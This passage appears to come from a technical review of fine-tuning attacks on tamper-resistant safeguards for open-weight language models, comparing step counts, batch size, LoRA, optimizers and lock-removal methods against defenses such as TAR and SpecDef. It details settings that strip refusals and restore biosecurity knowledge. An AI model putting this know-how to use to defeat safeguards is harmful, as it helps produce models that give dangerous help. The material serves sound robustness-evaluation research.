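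In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues show how much these details vary by listing the largest attacks in ten earlier works that tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. Four of the ten used at most 20 steps. The table shows *Deep Ignorance* and the other six, which are by Łucki and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, Muhamed and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues.

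| Work | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
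| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Each figure is the maximum across that work's experiments, so for the earlier works the last column is an upper limit and may not describe any single run. Even so, the works rank differently by steps than by examples. Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues did in their conference paper, but may have processed only a twentieth as many examples. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 20 times as many steps as those in the TAR paper, and at least 2.5 times as many examples. The number of steps in a test also isn't the number needed to break a defense. For example, some of Qi and colleagues' runs continued long after the attack had succeeded.

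Much of the gap between claimed robustness and the results of outside tests comes from the choice of attack, and only part from the number of steps. Judged by step count alone, the gentler attack that broke TAR would look weaker than the longest attacks TAR reportedly withstood.

Evaluators can check whether an attack was long enough by doubling its length and verifying that its success doesn't increase. Zloczower and colleagues take this check from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for testing image classifiers and similar systems. Carlini and colleagues note that few attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For fine-tuning, each length should have a separate run with its own schedule, because a checkpoint partway through a long run is not a complete short attack. Attacks of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps take 7,500 steps in total, less than twice the longest run.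 The evaluator should also keep the most harmful checkpoint that still meets the utility constraint, since harmfulness can fall again late in a run, as it did for Qwen3 with VAA.

Doubling the length of the attack would have exposed the weakness of RepNoise, which failed in its developers' own tests when they added a second epoch at 8×10⁻⁵. It would have missed the weakness of TAR. In one of the attacks that TAR withstood, the attacker's loss stopped improving after 200 steps, so more steps would probably have changed nothing. When extra steps don't change the result, it can mean that the attack has reached its full effect or that it got stuck early, and the training loss helps to distinguish the two. If the loss on the harmful data is low and the model still refuses new harmful requests, the defense has survived a working attack. If the loss stays high, the evaluator should change the learning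 rate or the warm-up before adding steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when attacks failed to restore dangerous knowledge, the model had low accuracy on the subjects it was meant to retain, which is another sign that those attacks had damaged it.

### Batch size in its own right

Batch size has two effects that are easy to confuse. With a fixed number of steps, a larger batch means more data. With a fixed amount of data, it means fewer steps. A rough calculation for AdamW shows how different the results can be. Suppose a weight has an average gradient $g$, and single examples vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over a batch of $b$ examples reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/b$, so the weight moves in its consistent direction by about

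$$\frac{\eta\,g}{\sqrt{g^2+\sigma^2/b}}$$

per step. If $\sigma$ is ten times $g$, this is $0.20\,\eta$ at batch size 4 and $0.62\,\eta$ at batch size 64. With the number of steps fixed, the larger batch moves the weight about three times as far, using 16 times the data. With the data fixed, there are only a sixteenth as many steps, and the weight moves about a fifth as far. An attacker could make up the difference by raising the learning rate.

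The tests of PATCHER are the most direct evidence. As the batch size rose from 4 to 16, harmful answers from the model with ordinary refusal training fell from 51.1% to 31.9%. The calculation predicts this drop if the attack made the same number of passes over its data, because the steps would have fallen from 2,000 to 500. The drop is surprising if the attack kept its 2,000 steps, and the paper doesn't state which it did. The PATCHER model gave the most harmful answers at batch size 8 (31.3%), compared with 20.9% at batch size 4 and 19.7% at 16. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ throughout, so these tests don't show what a larger batch could achieve with a rate chosen to suit it.

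The apparent effect of batch size in TAR's original tests may have been due to chance. No published study has compared batch sizes on a defended model using several seeds and a learning rate tuned for each size. Hardware does little to restrict the attacker's choice of batch size, because training software can compute gradients on a few examples at a time and add them up before updating the weights. Zloczower and colleagues used this method to reach batch size 8 with four examples in memory.

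## LoRA against full-parameter fine-tuning

An attacker with limited hardware will probably train a LoRA adapter, because it needs far less memory than full-parameter fine-tuning. Against the TAR defense, switching from full-parameter fine-tuning to LoRA, with no other change, turned a failed attack into an almost complete success. But most of the gap between the two methods closes when full-parameter attacks use better settings.

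### Attacks on TAR with and without an adapter

Tamirisa and colleagues ran two LoRA attacks on each of their three TAR models. These used the same text and settings as two full-parameter attacks: AdamW, batch size 64, 500 steps, and a constant learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ or 4×10⁻⁵. The adapter had rank 16 and $\alpha = 32$, and it covered seven weight matrices in every layer. For Llama-3-8B, it has about 42 million trainable parameters, roughly 0.5% of the model. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, averaged over three runs of each attack. The last row gives the best result from any full-parameter attack in the paper.

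| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 71% | 48% | 46% |
| TAR before the attack | 28% | 28% | 24% |
| Full-parameter, 2×10⁻⁵ | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Full-parameter, 4×10⁻⁵ | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| LoRA, 2×10⁻⁵ | 68% | 38% | 36% |
| LoRA, 4×10⁻⁵ | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| Best full-parameter attack | 61% | 38% | 36% |

On the biosecurity model, LoRA at 2×10⁻⁵ restored nearly all the accuracy that TAR had removed, while the matching full-parameter attack restored none. The LoRA attack was also reliable. Its three runs averaged 68%, so even if two had reached the undefended model's 71%, the third would have reached about 62%. On the other two models, the same LoRA attack restored about half of the lost accuracy.

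Qi and colleagues compared two 1,000-step attacks, Original 2 and Original 4, that differ only in whether they use LoRA, and confirmed that LoRA largely breaks the biosecurity model. The LoRA attack used about 20% less compute. At 1,000 steps, the full-parameter attack also succeeded with some seeds, so LoRA's advantage was partly that it succeeded more reliably. They point out that TAR's developers reported this weakness but did not stress it in their security claims, and that it could count as a security failure if the threat model allows attackers to use LoRA.

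Zhang's (2025) MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR against both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without a safeguard, but whether the same attack succeeded could depend on the initialization. LoRA can add to this variation because the seed sets the random starting values of $A$ as well as the order of the data, while full-parameter training always starts from the released weights. Other LoRA attacks may therefore be less dependable than the one at 2×10⁻⁵ in the table.

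### How a low-rank correction moves the model

Both kinds of attack start from the released model, but a LoRA attack leaves it much more slowly. A rough calculation shows by how much. Let $x$ be the input to a weight matrix with $k$ columns, and let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $A$. Suppose the attack repeats one example, so that every gradient keeps its sign. The first AdamW step then changes each output of the matrix by about

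$$\eta\sum_{j=1}^{k}|x_j| \;\text{ (full-parameter)} \qquad\qquad \eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}|a_i\cdot x| \;\text{ (LoRA)}$$

Training software usually draws the entries of $A$ from between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$. For a typical input, the ratio of the LoRA attack's total effect to the full-parameter attack's total effect after $t$ steps is then about

$$\rho(t) \approx \alpha\left[\frac{0.58}{k} + \eta\,(t-1)\right]$$

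The term $0.58/k$ comes from the random starting values of $A$, and $\eta(t-1)$ comes from training $A$, which has no effect while $B$ is zero and matters more as $B$ grows. With $\alpha = 32$, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and 4,096 columns, the usual number in Llama-3-8B, the ratio is 0.0045 at step 1, 0.02 at step 30 and 0.32 at step 500. Real gradients change sign, so these figures are only a guide.

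LoRA therefore has a kind of built-in warm-up, even at a constant learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also reports that the effective learning rate rises during training as $B$ approaches $A$ in size. By this estimate, LoRA has only about 2% of the full-parameter effect over the first 30 steps. Over the same number of steps, the long warm-up that broke TAR let a weight move about 15% as far as a constant schedule would.

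The rank $r$ does not appear in the ratio, because the $r$ components contribute similar amounts and the factor $1/r$ averages them. Thinking Machines Lab also found that this factor makes the best learning rate nearly independent of rank. But many users raise $\alpha$ along with the rank, which also increases the effective step. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate either stays roughly constant across ranks or falls in inverse proportion to rank, depending on the initialization and the scaling factor. An evaluator who raises only the rank, hoping for a stronger attack, may therefore also change the step size.

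LoRA's performance also depends on which weight matrices it adapts. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did worse when it covered only the attention matrices, even when a higher rank gave it the same number of trainable parameters. The attacks on TAR also covered the other large matrices, so they did not have this weakness.

A low-rank correction is also limited to a few directions. At the start of training, it responds to an input only through the $r$ numbers $a_i \cdot x$, and 16 random directions out of 4,096 capture about 0.4% of the squared length of any given input. Training turns the rows of $A$ toward more useful directions, but the total change to each matrix never exceeds rank 16. Full-parameter training can make every change that LoRA can and many more, so LoRA's success against TAR must come from the path the training takes rather than from reaching weights that full-parameter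 training can't.

### Why TAR failed against LoRA

Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the weakness to the attacks they simulated while building the defense. Those attacks were all full-parameter for all three models. Adding a simulated attack had already fixed a different weakness, and they expect more fixes of this kind to be easy, though they report none for LoRA. TAR could also simulate LoRA attacks, because it needs only the total change that an attack makes to the weights, and the product $BA$ gives that change directly.

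*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* offers a reason why protection against one method might not carry over to the other. LoRA leaves weight matrices with "intruder dimensions", new dominant directions that do not appear after full fine-tuning. A model trained only against full-parameter changes has not been trained against changes of this kind. The link to TAR is conjecture, because the finding concerns fine-tuning in general.

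The other possible explanation is step size. TAR may work by making large early updates destructive, which LoRA would avoid because its early updates are tiny. The biosecurity results fit this well, because full-parameter attacks at 2×10⁻⁶, a tenth of the usual rate, also restored accuracy to about 60%. Doubling the LoRA rate lowered the recovered accuracy on all three TAR models, by 6, 6 and 2 points. The same doubling lowered the average biosecurity accuracy by only one point, from 71% to 70%, on four other unlearning methods that Tamirisa and colleagues attacked for comparison. These are small differences between averages of three runs, but they suggest that TAR remains somewhat sensitive to step size even under LoRA.

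Qi and colleagues plotted the exploding gradients only for full-parameter attacks, so there is no direct evidence on whether a LoRA attack on TAR begins with a similar spike.

Step size probably accounts for most of the difference between LoRA and full-parameter attacks on the biosecurity model, but the results for the chemical-security and cybersecurity models are harder to explain by small steps alone. Full-parameter attacks at 2×10⁻⁶ reached at most 30% and 26% on these two models, while LoRA reached 38% and 36%. LoRA may do better because it changes the model slowly at first and then faster, whereas a constant rate of 2×10⁻⁶ stays slow for all 500 steps. Alternatively, the shape of the change may matter, as the developers' explanation implies. A full-parameter attack with a 100-step warm-up to 2×10⁻⁵ would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it matched LoRA on both models, a slow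 start followed by larger steps would be enough to explain the difference.

### Equal learning rates are not equal attacks

The same learning rate produces a much smaller effective step in LoRA than in full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both does not make a controlled comparison. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends a rate about ten times higher for LoRA, and warns that people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the same company, reports preliminary evidence that the ratio is about 15 in short runs, perhaps those under 100 steps, and falls to about 10 in longer ones. That fits the calculation above, since a short run ends before $B$ has grown much.

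*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an even larger gap. Across Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the best LoRA rate was about 10⁻³ at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In case-by-case comparisons, the best tested LoRA rate was typically about 33 times the best tested full-parameter rate. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found a lower best LoRA rate on Llama-2-7B, where average accuracy was 77.6% near 2×10⁻⁴, but only 66.2% at 5×10⁻⁵ and 61.1% at 5×10⁻⁴. The two papers' best LoRA rates differ by about a factor of five, so no single conversion from full-parameter to LoRA rates is reliable.

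By these figures, the LoRA attacks on TAR ran at between a fiftieth and a fifth of a good LoRA rate, while the full-parameter attacks ran close to a good full-parameter rate, which is about 3×10⁻⁵ (10⁻³ divided by 33). This comparison would have put LoRA at a disadvantage on an ordinary model, but the low rate probably helped against TAR, because the defense is weakest against small steps. An evaluator who followed the usual advice and ran LoRA at 10⁻³ might have found that TAR resisted the attack.

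Converting learning rates by a rule of thumb is therefore no fairer than keeping them equal. Each method needs its own search on the defended model. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a matched search on a harmless task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. The search covered several rates for each method with five seeds, and used validation data to choose between them. The rate matters even over a narrow range. In one of the paper's LoRA experiments, halving the planned rate raised the score by 1.7 points and doubling it lowered the score by 5.8.

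### Comparisons with each method tuned

TamperBench comes closest to a fair comparison of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning as attacks, because Hossain and colleagues tuned each attack separately on each of 21 models. After tuning, the mean harmfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.82 for full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

Only five of the 21 models in that average had a special defense, and all five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a sizeable difference on one of them might barely change the average. The scores also measure refusals, whereas LoRA's largest lead over full-parameter training was in recovering biosecurity knowledge.

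Removing refusals seems to need little capacity even in large models. Using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues raised harmfulness to 0.86 in Qwen3-32B and 0.93 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The 8-billion-parameter models of the same families reached 0.81 and 0.83 under LoRA attacks. Hossain and colleagues did not run full-parameter attacks on the two larger models, so these results show that LoRA is sufficient at that size but not how it compares with full-parameter fine-tuning.

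The last row of the TAR table is the best evidence on how the two methods compare at recovering knowledge. When the other settings could vary, full-parameter attacks matched LoRA on the chemical-security and cybersecurity models and came within 7 points of it on the biosecurity model, where the gap at equal settings had been 43 points. These full-parameter attacks used a lower learning rate with a short warm-up on the biosecurity model, a schedule with repeated cosine decay on the cybersecurity model, and a mixture of training texts on the chemical-security model.

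Some of the remaining 7 points may have nothing to do with TAR. On the four other unlearning methods, LoRA at 2×10⁻⁵ brought average biosecurity accuracy to 71%, and full-parameter training at 2×10⁻⁶ brought it to between 66% and 67%. LoRA may do less damage to the model's existing knowledge, since *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA causes less forgetting. However, Tamirisa and colleagues tried 24 full-parameter attacks on the biosecurity model and only two LoRA attacks, which favors full-parameter training in the comparison. A wider LoRA search could find a stronger attack.

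Adapter choice therefore seems to matter mainly when an evaluator fixes the other settings, as TAR's developers did in their matched pairs. An evaluator with a small budget still has good reason to include LoRA, because an attacker is likely to prefer the method that uses less compute when both do equal harm. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, says LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

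Testing many variants of LoRA is probably less useful. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with several proposed improvements on ordinary tasks and found that they performed similarly once each had a well-tuned learning rate. One variant, PiSSA, consistently needed a lower rate than plain LoRA, so comparing the two at the same rate would have given misleading results.

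## Optimizer choice

Different optimizers turn the same gradient into steps of different sizes and directions. A defense that shrinks gradients or makes large steps unstable can therefore work well against one optimizer and hardly at all against another.

### How SGD, AdamW and Muon use a gradient

Suppose a defense makes every gradient on harmful data 100 times smaller. At an unchanged learning rate, an SGD attack then moves the weights 100 times more slowly. AdamW divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones, so the factor almost cancels:

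$$\frac{\hat m/100}{\sqrt{\hat v}/100+\varepsilon}=\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+100\,\varepsilon}$$

The defense has the same effect as raising $\varepsilon$ from its usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. In a model with eight billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, a typical entry of the gradient is about 1.1×10⁻⁵. The update for such a weight would fall from 99.9% of the learning rate to 92%, and the attacker could undo most of this reduction by lowering $\varepsilon$.

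Shrinking harmful gradients does slow AdamW when harmful and harmless examples share a batch and the harmless gradients stay large. AdamW divides by the size of the combined gradient, so the harmful part moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as the harmless part. An attacker with open weights can avoid this by training on harmful examples alone. Even an attacker using SGD can compensate by multiplying the learning rate by 100, provided the larger steps don't make training unstable.

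Muon is a newer optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, list Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the large models pretrained with it. Muon adds up recent gradients in a matrix $M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t$, which has a singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ hold directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each one. Muon drops the strengths:

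$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, UV^\top$$

In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications. Making all gradients 100 times smaller changes only $\Sigma$, so the update stays the same.

AdamW and Muon both ignore the overall size of the gradient, but they can move in different directions. Take the gradient

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient combines a direction of strength 10, in which all four entries have the same sign, with one of strength 0.1, in which the diagonal entries have the opposite sign to the other two. SGD moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second. AdamW's first update subtracts $\eta$ from all four weights, because all four gradients are positive, so it does not move the weights along the weak direction. For Muon, $UV^\top$ is the identity matrix, so the update moves the weights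 equally far in both directions. In principle, a defense that weakens only the harmful directions of a gradient could hold against SGD and AdamW but fail against Muon.

Learning rates don't carry over between AdamW and Muon. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the entries of $UV^\top$ have a typical size of 1/64, so plain Muon moves a weight about 1/64 as far as AdamW does at the same rate. Some implementations rescale the update to compensate. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tested PATCHER against a Muon attack, but the attack was weak even against the model with ordinary refusal training, so PATCHER's low score in that test is not evidence that it resists Muon.

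### Slowing convergence with curvature

A defense can also make the loss curve so sharply in some directions that only tiny steps are stable. Consider a quadratic loss with curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$, where $x_i$ is the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent gives

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i x_i^2, \qquad x_i \leftarrow (1-\eta h_i)\,x_i$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta h_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so training is stable only when $\eta < 2/h_{\max}$. Suppose the largest curvature is 10 and the direction the attacker needs has a curvature of 0.1. With the learning rate set to $1/h_{\max} = 0.1$, the distance in that direction falls by 1% per step and reaches a hundredth of its starting value after 459 steps. If the defense raises the largest curvature to 1,000, the same rule gives a learning rate of 0.001, and the same progress takes about 46,000 steps.

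Better optimizers ease this limit. For convex losses, Nesterov's accelerated method has a guaranteed bound on the number of steps that grows only with the square root of the largest curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature raises the bound tenfold. AdamW scales each weight's update separately, which helps if the high curvature belongs to a few individual weights but much less if the high-curvature direction combines thousands of them.

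In the 2025 workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed using curvature to lock a model against all further training. They reported a proof that a network's weight matrices alone are enough to control the relevant curvature, and early experiments in which the lock worked. They compared such locks to digital rights management, which is backed by laws against circumvention.

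*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, SpecDef, more fully. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts a second matrix after it that divides the same components by $\alpha$. The product equals the original matrix, so the model's answers hardly change. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, benchmark scores changed by at most about one point.

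However, training changes the two matrices separately. The second one now receives inputs up to $\alpha$ times larger, so the same change to its weights has up to $\alpha$ times the effect on the output. AdamW's normalization lets an attacker overcome a defense that shrinks gradients, but it doesn't help here because it keeps the steps at their usual size instead of shrinking them to offset the larger effect.

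The experiments altered 25 singular values in each of five layers and used three seeds. The table covers AdamW attacks that trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers. Each cell gives the average number of steps until harmfulness passed 0.60 or perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) doubled, with the average final harmfulness in brackets.

| Learning rate | No lock | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 | $\alpha$ = 1,000,000 |
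|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 (0.62) | 33 (0.67) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.04) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 (0.65) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.27) | 10 (0.03) |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 40 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) | 10 (0.16) | 10 (0.03) |

At the largest multiplier, perplexity doubled within ten steps at every learning rate and with every seed. A smaller multiplier can help the attacker. With $\alpha$ at 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, harmfulness passed the threshold about nine times sooner than without the lock, although perplexity doubled with at least one seed. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that small multipliers can speed up adaptive optimizers and don't recommend such multipliers as protection.

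They also tried three optimizers that use curvature or matrix structure: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. The target was a Llama-3.1-8B from which an unlearning method called ELM had removed biosecurity knowledge. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, AdamW diverged at every tested learning rate with every seed. Muon did better at a rate of 10⁻⁵, where some runs did not diverge and average accuracy reached 50%, but it always diverged with $\alpha$ at 100,000. The tests may understate Muon's performance, because results without a lock suggest that its learning rates were too low. In that setting, Muon took 316 steps to pass 60% accuracy at its highest tested rate, 5×10⁻⁵, while AdamW took 33 at 3×10⁻⁵.

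Earlier defenses slow an attack much less. In the same paper, AdamW raised biosecurity accuracy above 60% against each of the ten defenses in the comparison at one or more learning rates. At rates from 5×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁵, passing 60% took 10 to 30 steps on the undefended Llama-3.1, 30 to 40 with RepNoise and 66 to 126 with TAR. At 10⁻⁶, TAR held for all 510 steps of the attack. The public TAR biosecurity model had shown the opposite pattern, failing at low rates and often holding at 2×10⁻⁵, so two versions of one defense can fail at different learning rates. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning the format of the test, because even the undefended model rose from 48% to over 60%.

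### How an attacker can remove the lock

Rosati and colleagues (2026) concede that SpecDef gives no security against a knowledgeable attacker. The simplest attack is to multiply each altered matrix by the one that compensates for it, which restores the original. They mention this attack and do not try to hide the inserted matrices. The same algebra suggests that an attacker could also freeze the altered pairs and train the remaining layers, whose gradients are the same as before SpecDef was applied.

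The paper proves that a more general attack works on any defense of this type, even if the matrices are hidden. An attacker can split a matrix whose largest singular value is $M$ into $k$ matrices whose largest singular values are $M^{1/k}$. In tests on one locked layer, one added layer was enough to restore training for $\alpha = 10^5$, two for $10^6$ and three for $10^9$, which left multipliers of about 316, 100 and 178 per matrix. Attacks that left a multiplier of 1,000 or more failed, so success seems to depend on how much amplification remains in each matrix.

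The attack makes the model larger. For a 360-million-parameter model with every layer locked, undoing $\alpha = 10^5$ required about four times as many parameters as the locked model had, and undoing $10^7$ required about ten times as many. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This is a real burden for the attacker, but the defender's hundredfold increase in $\alpha$ raised the number of parameters needed only about two and a half times.

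Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend convergence control against accidental removal of safeguards, not against determined attackers. Even for that purpose, SpecDef's blocking of harmless fine-tuning is a drawback, though some developers may accept it. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues argue that concern about unauthorized changes can sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users adapt a model.

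### A search over optimizers

Hossain and colleagues tested whether evaluators miss stronger attacks by using only AdamW. They searched over settings for three versions of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running 70 trials of each. The first version used AdamW and 64 harmful examples, and its best trials reached a harmfulness score of about 0.63. The second also let the search choose SGD or AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. This produced no stronger attacks, and the best trials still used AdamW. The third increased the harmful data to 3,000 examples, which raised the best scores to around 0.7 with a similar loss of general ability.

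Hossain and colleagues conclude that AdamW is a reasonable default, and the evidence for this model supports that. AdaFactor normalizes gradients much as Adam does, so its similar result is unsurprising. The comparison with SGD is less informative if the search kept TamperBench's usual upper limit of 10⁻³ on the learning rate. An AdamW step at 10⁻⁴ moves the 42 million trainable parameters of a rank-16 adapter a total distance of about 0.65, while an SGD step at 10⁻³ with a gradient norm of 1 moves them only 0.001. SGD may therefore have done badly because the search never tried a high enough learning rate for it.

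The test also left out Muon and used a model with no special defense. It can't rule out that another optimizer would break a particular defense more easily, or that the best optimizer depends on how the model was first trained.

### Matching the optimizer used in pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that the attacker's optimizer did matter for models pretrained with Muon. The models had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge. The defense filters medical documents out of the pretraining data. Every 50 pretraining steps, it also takes one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents to lower the probability the model assigns to medical text.

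The attack fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until the model predicted new medical text as well as one pretrained on unfiltered data. A model with filtering alone needed only 0.10 million tokens, or two to three steps. The largest defended model needed about 20 times as many tokens, 2.09 million, or about 51 steps.

AdamW was slower than Muon at breaking the models pretrained with Muon, so using it to attack them would have made the defense look stronger than it was. Glarou and Jaggi therefore attacked every model with the optimizer used in its pretraining and chose the learning rate that needed the fewest tokens. In each case, the next lower and next higher rates did worse. The best rate sometimes depended on the defense. For the 113-million-parameter models pretrained with AdamW, it was 5×10⁻⁴ with filtering alone and 10⁻³ with gradient ascent added. AdamW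 worked fastest with a three-step warm-up and Muon with none.

The optimizer also affected the defense. When ordinary pretraining and gradient ascent shared the optimizer's running averages, the models were much worse at medical text before the attack than with separate averages, but most of the extra damage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. For the 224-million-parameter model pretrained with AdamW, sharing the averages tripled the defense's initial effect on medical loss, but the attacker needed only 2.47 times as many tokens as with the filtered model, compared with 3.35 times when the averages were separate.

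*DETER* cites two studies for the mismatch between optimizers. *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (Jingyuan Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported it, and Qu and colleagues reproduced it in a controlled experiment. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on the same 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text at the best learning rate for each method. The table gives perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

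| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full-parameter, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

With full-parameter fine-tuning, each model did better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The gap was 0.023 for the model pretrained with Muon and 0.009 for the other. LoRA reduced these gaps to 0.014 and 0.002.

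Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different solutions that the two optimizers tend to reach. Suppose a model has to learn two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ so that $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Starting from zero and taking ever smaller steps, a simplified Adam reaches (0.25, 0.25), which keeps the largest weight as small as possible. A simplified Muon reaches (0.3, 0.1), the solution with the shortest weight vector. In a large network, these differences give the weight matrices different structures, and fine-tuning with the other optimizer may disrupt what the model has learned. Consistent with this, a mismatched model did best at a lower learning rate. LoRA limits how much the weights can change, which would explain the smaller gaps.

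The effect also appears in a larger model, though not on every task. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, and reached 61.7% on grade-school math with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The two optimizers were level on commonsense questions, and with LoRA they were level on math as well.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW gives better results than Muon after fine-tuning once the pretraining data exceed a certain amount, and that larger models reach this point with less data per parameter. The models in *DETER* and the controlled experiment were pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than most released models. The size of the mismatch in those experiments may therefore not hold for current open-weight models.

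The results from TamperBench and *DETER* are compatible. Most open models were pretrained with Adam or a close variant, so AdamW was probably already the matching optimizer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the LoRA attack would have reduced the effect of any mismatch. AdamW is a sensible default for models pretrained this way. For a model pretrained with Muon, an evaluator who uses only AdamW may underestimate the attacker, particularly with full-parameter fine-tuning. If the developer doesn't disclose the pretraining optimizer, the evaluator can try both AdamW and Muon, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

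Attackers may still prefer AdamW for practical reasons. Muon needs the whole gradient of each weight matrix at once, and Qu and colleagues note that this makes it incompatible with the standard tools for splitting a large model's training across several processors. An attacker with limited engineering skill could avoid the problem by using AdamW with LoRA, though the attack would be somewhat slower on a model pretrained with Muon.

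## Searching over settings and reporting the strongest attack

Learning rate, warm-up, seed, number of steps, adapter and optimizer have each changed the outcome of an attack in at least one experiment, and the best value of one setting often depends on the others. An evaluator who tests a few familiar configurations can easily miss one that works. Some researchers now search over many configurations and judge a defense by the strongest attack they find.

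### Why the maximum counts

The argument for this standard has three premises. The attacker chooses the configuration, trying another one is cheap, and the defense claims to hold across a range $C$ of configurations. An attacker can then try several members of $C$ and keep the most harmful model that still works. With $h(c)$ as the harmfulness after an attack and $u(c)$ as the remaining ability, the developer has to plan for

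$$W(C)=\max\{\,h(c) : c\in C,\; u(c)\ge u_{\min}\,\}$$

The claim of resistance is true exactly when $W(C)$ is at or below the accepted limit $\varphi$, so a low average over $C$ is not enough.

These premises don't always hold. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service may set the learning rate itself, and one more run on a very large model can be expensive. A developer may also claim only that ordinary users won't damage the safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues call this an average-case safety problem, and contrast it with the worst-case security problem of stopping every adversary. For accidents, the settings that users typically choose matter more than the most damaging ones. But RepNoise and TAR are both meant to stop adversaries, so the strongest attack is the right test for them.

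Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them) adopted this standard earlier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines call for testing each defense with attacks designed for it. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks on every image and counts the classifier as robust on that image only if all four fail. Qi and colleagues also draw this parallel, noting that defenses published at leading conferences have repeatedly failed after slight changes to the attack or its code. They hope that work on open-weight models will avoid repeating this.

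AutoAttack picks the strongest attack separately for each image, while tests of fine-tuning usually report the single strongest run, which can understate the threat. If two attacked models each fulfil a different half of the harmful requests, the best single run scores 0.5, but an attacker who keeps both models can get an answer to every request.

### The checklist of Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues turned their experience with RepNoise and TAR into five recommendations for evaluators:

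1. Repeat each attack with several seeds and report the defense's worst result.
2. Use attack code that many people have already used and tested.
3. Either limit the claim to attacks that the defense reliably withstands, or test widely across everything the claim covers, including the learning rate, steps, dataset, warm-up and choice between full-parameter training and LoRA.
4. Run a broad set of ordinary benchmarks to find side effects.
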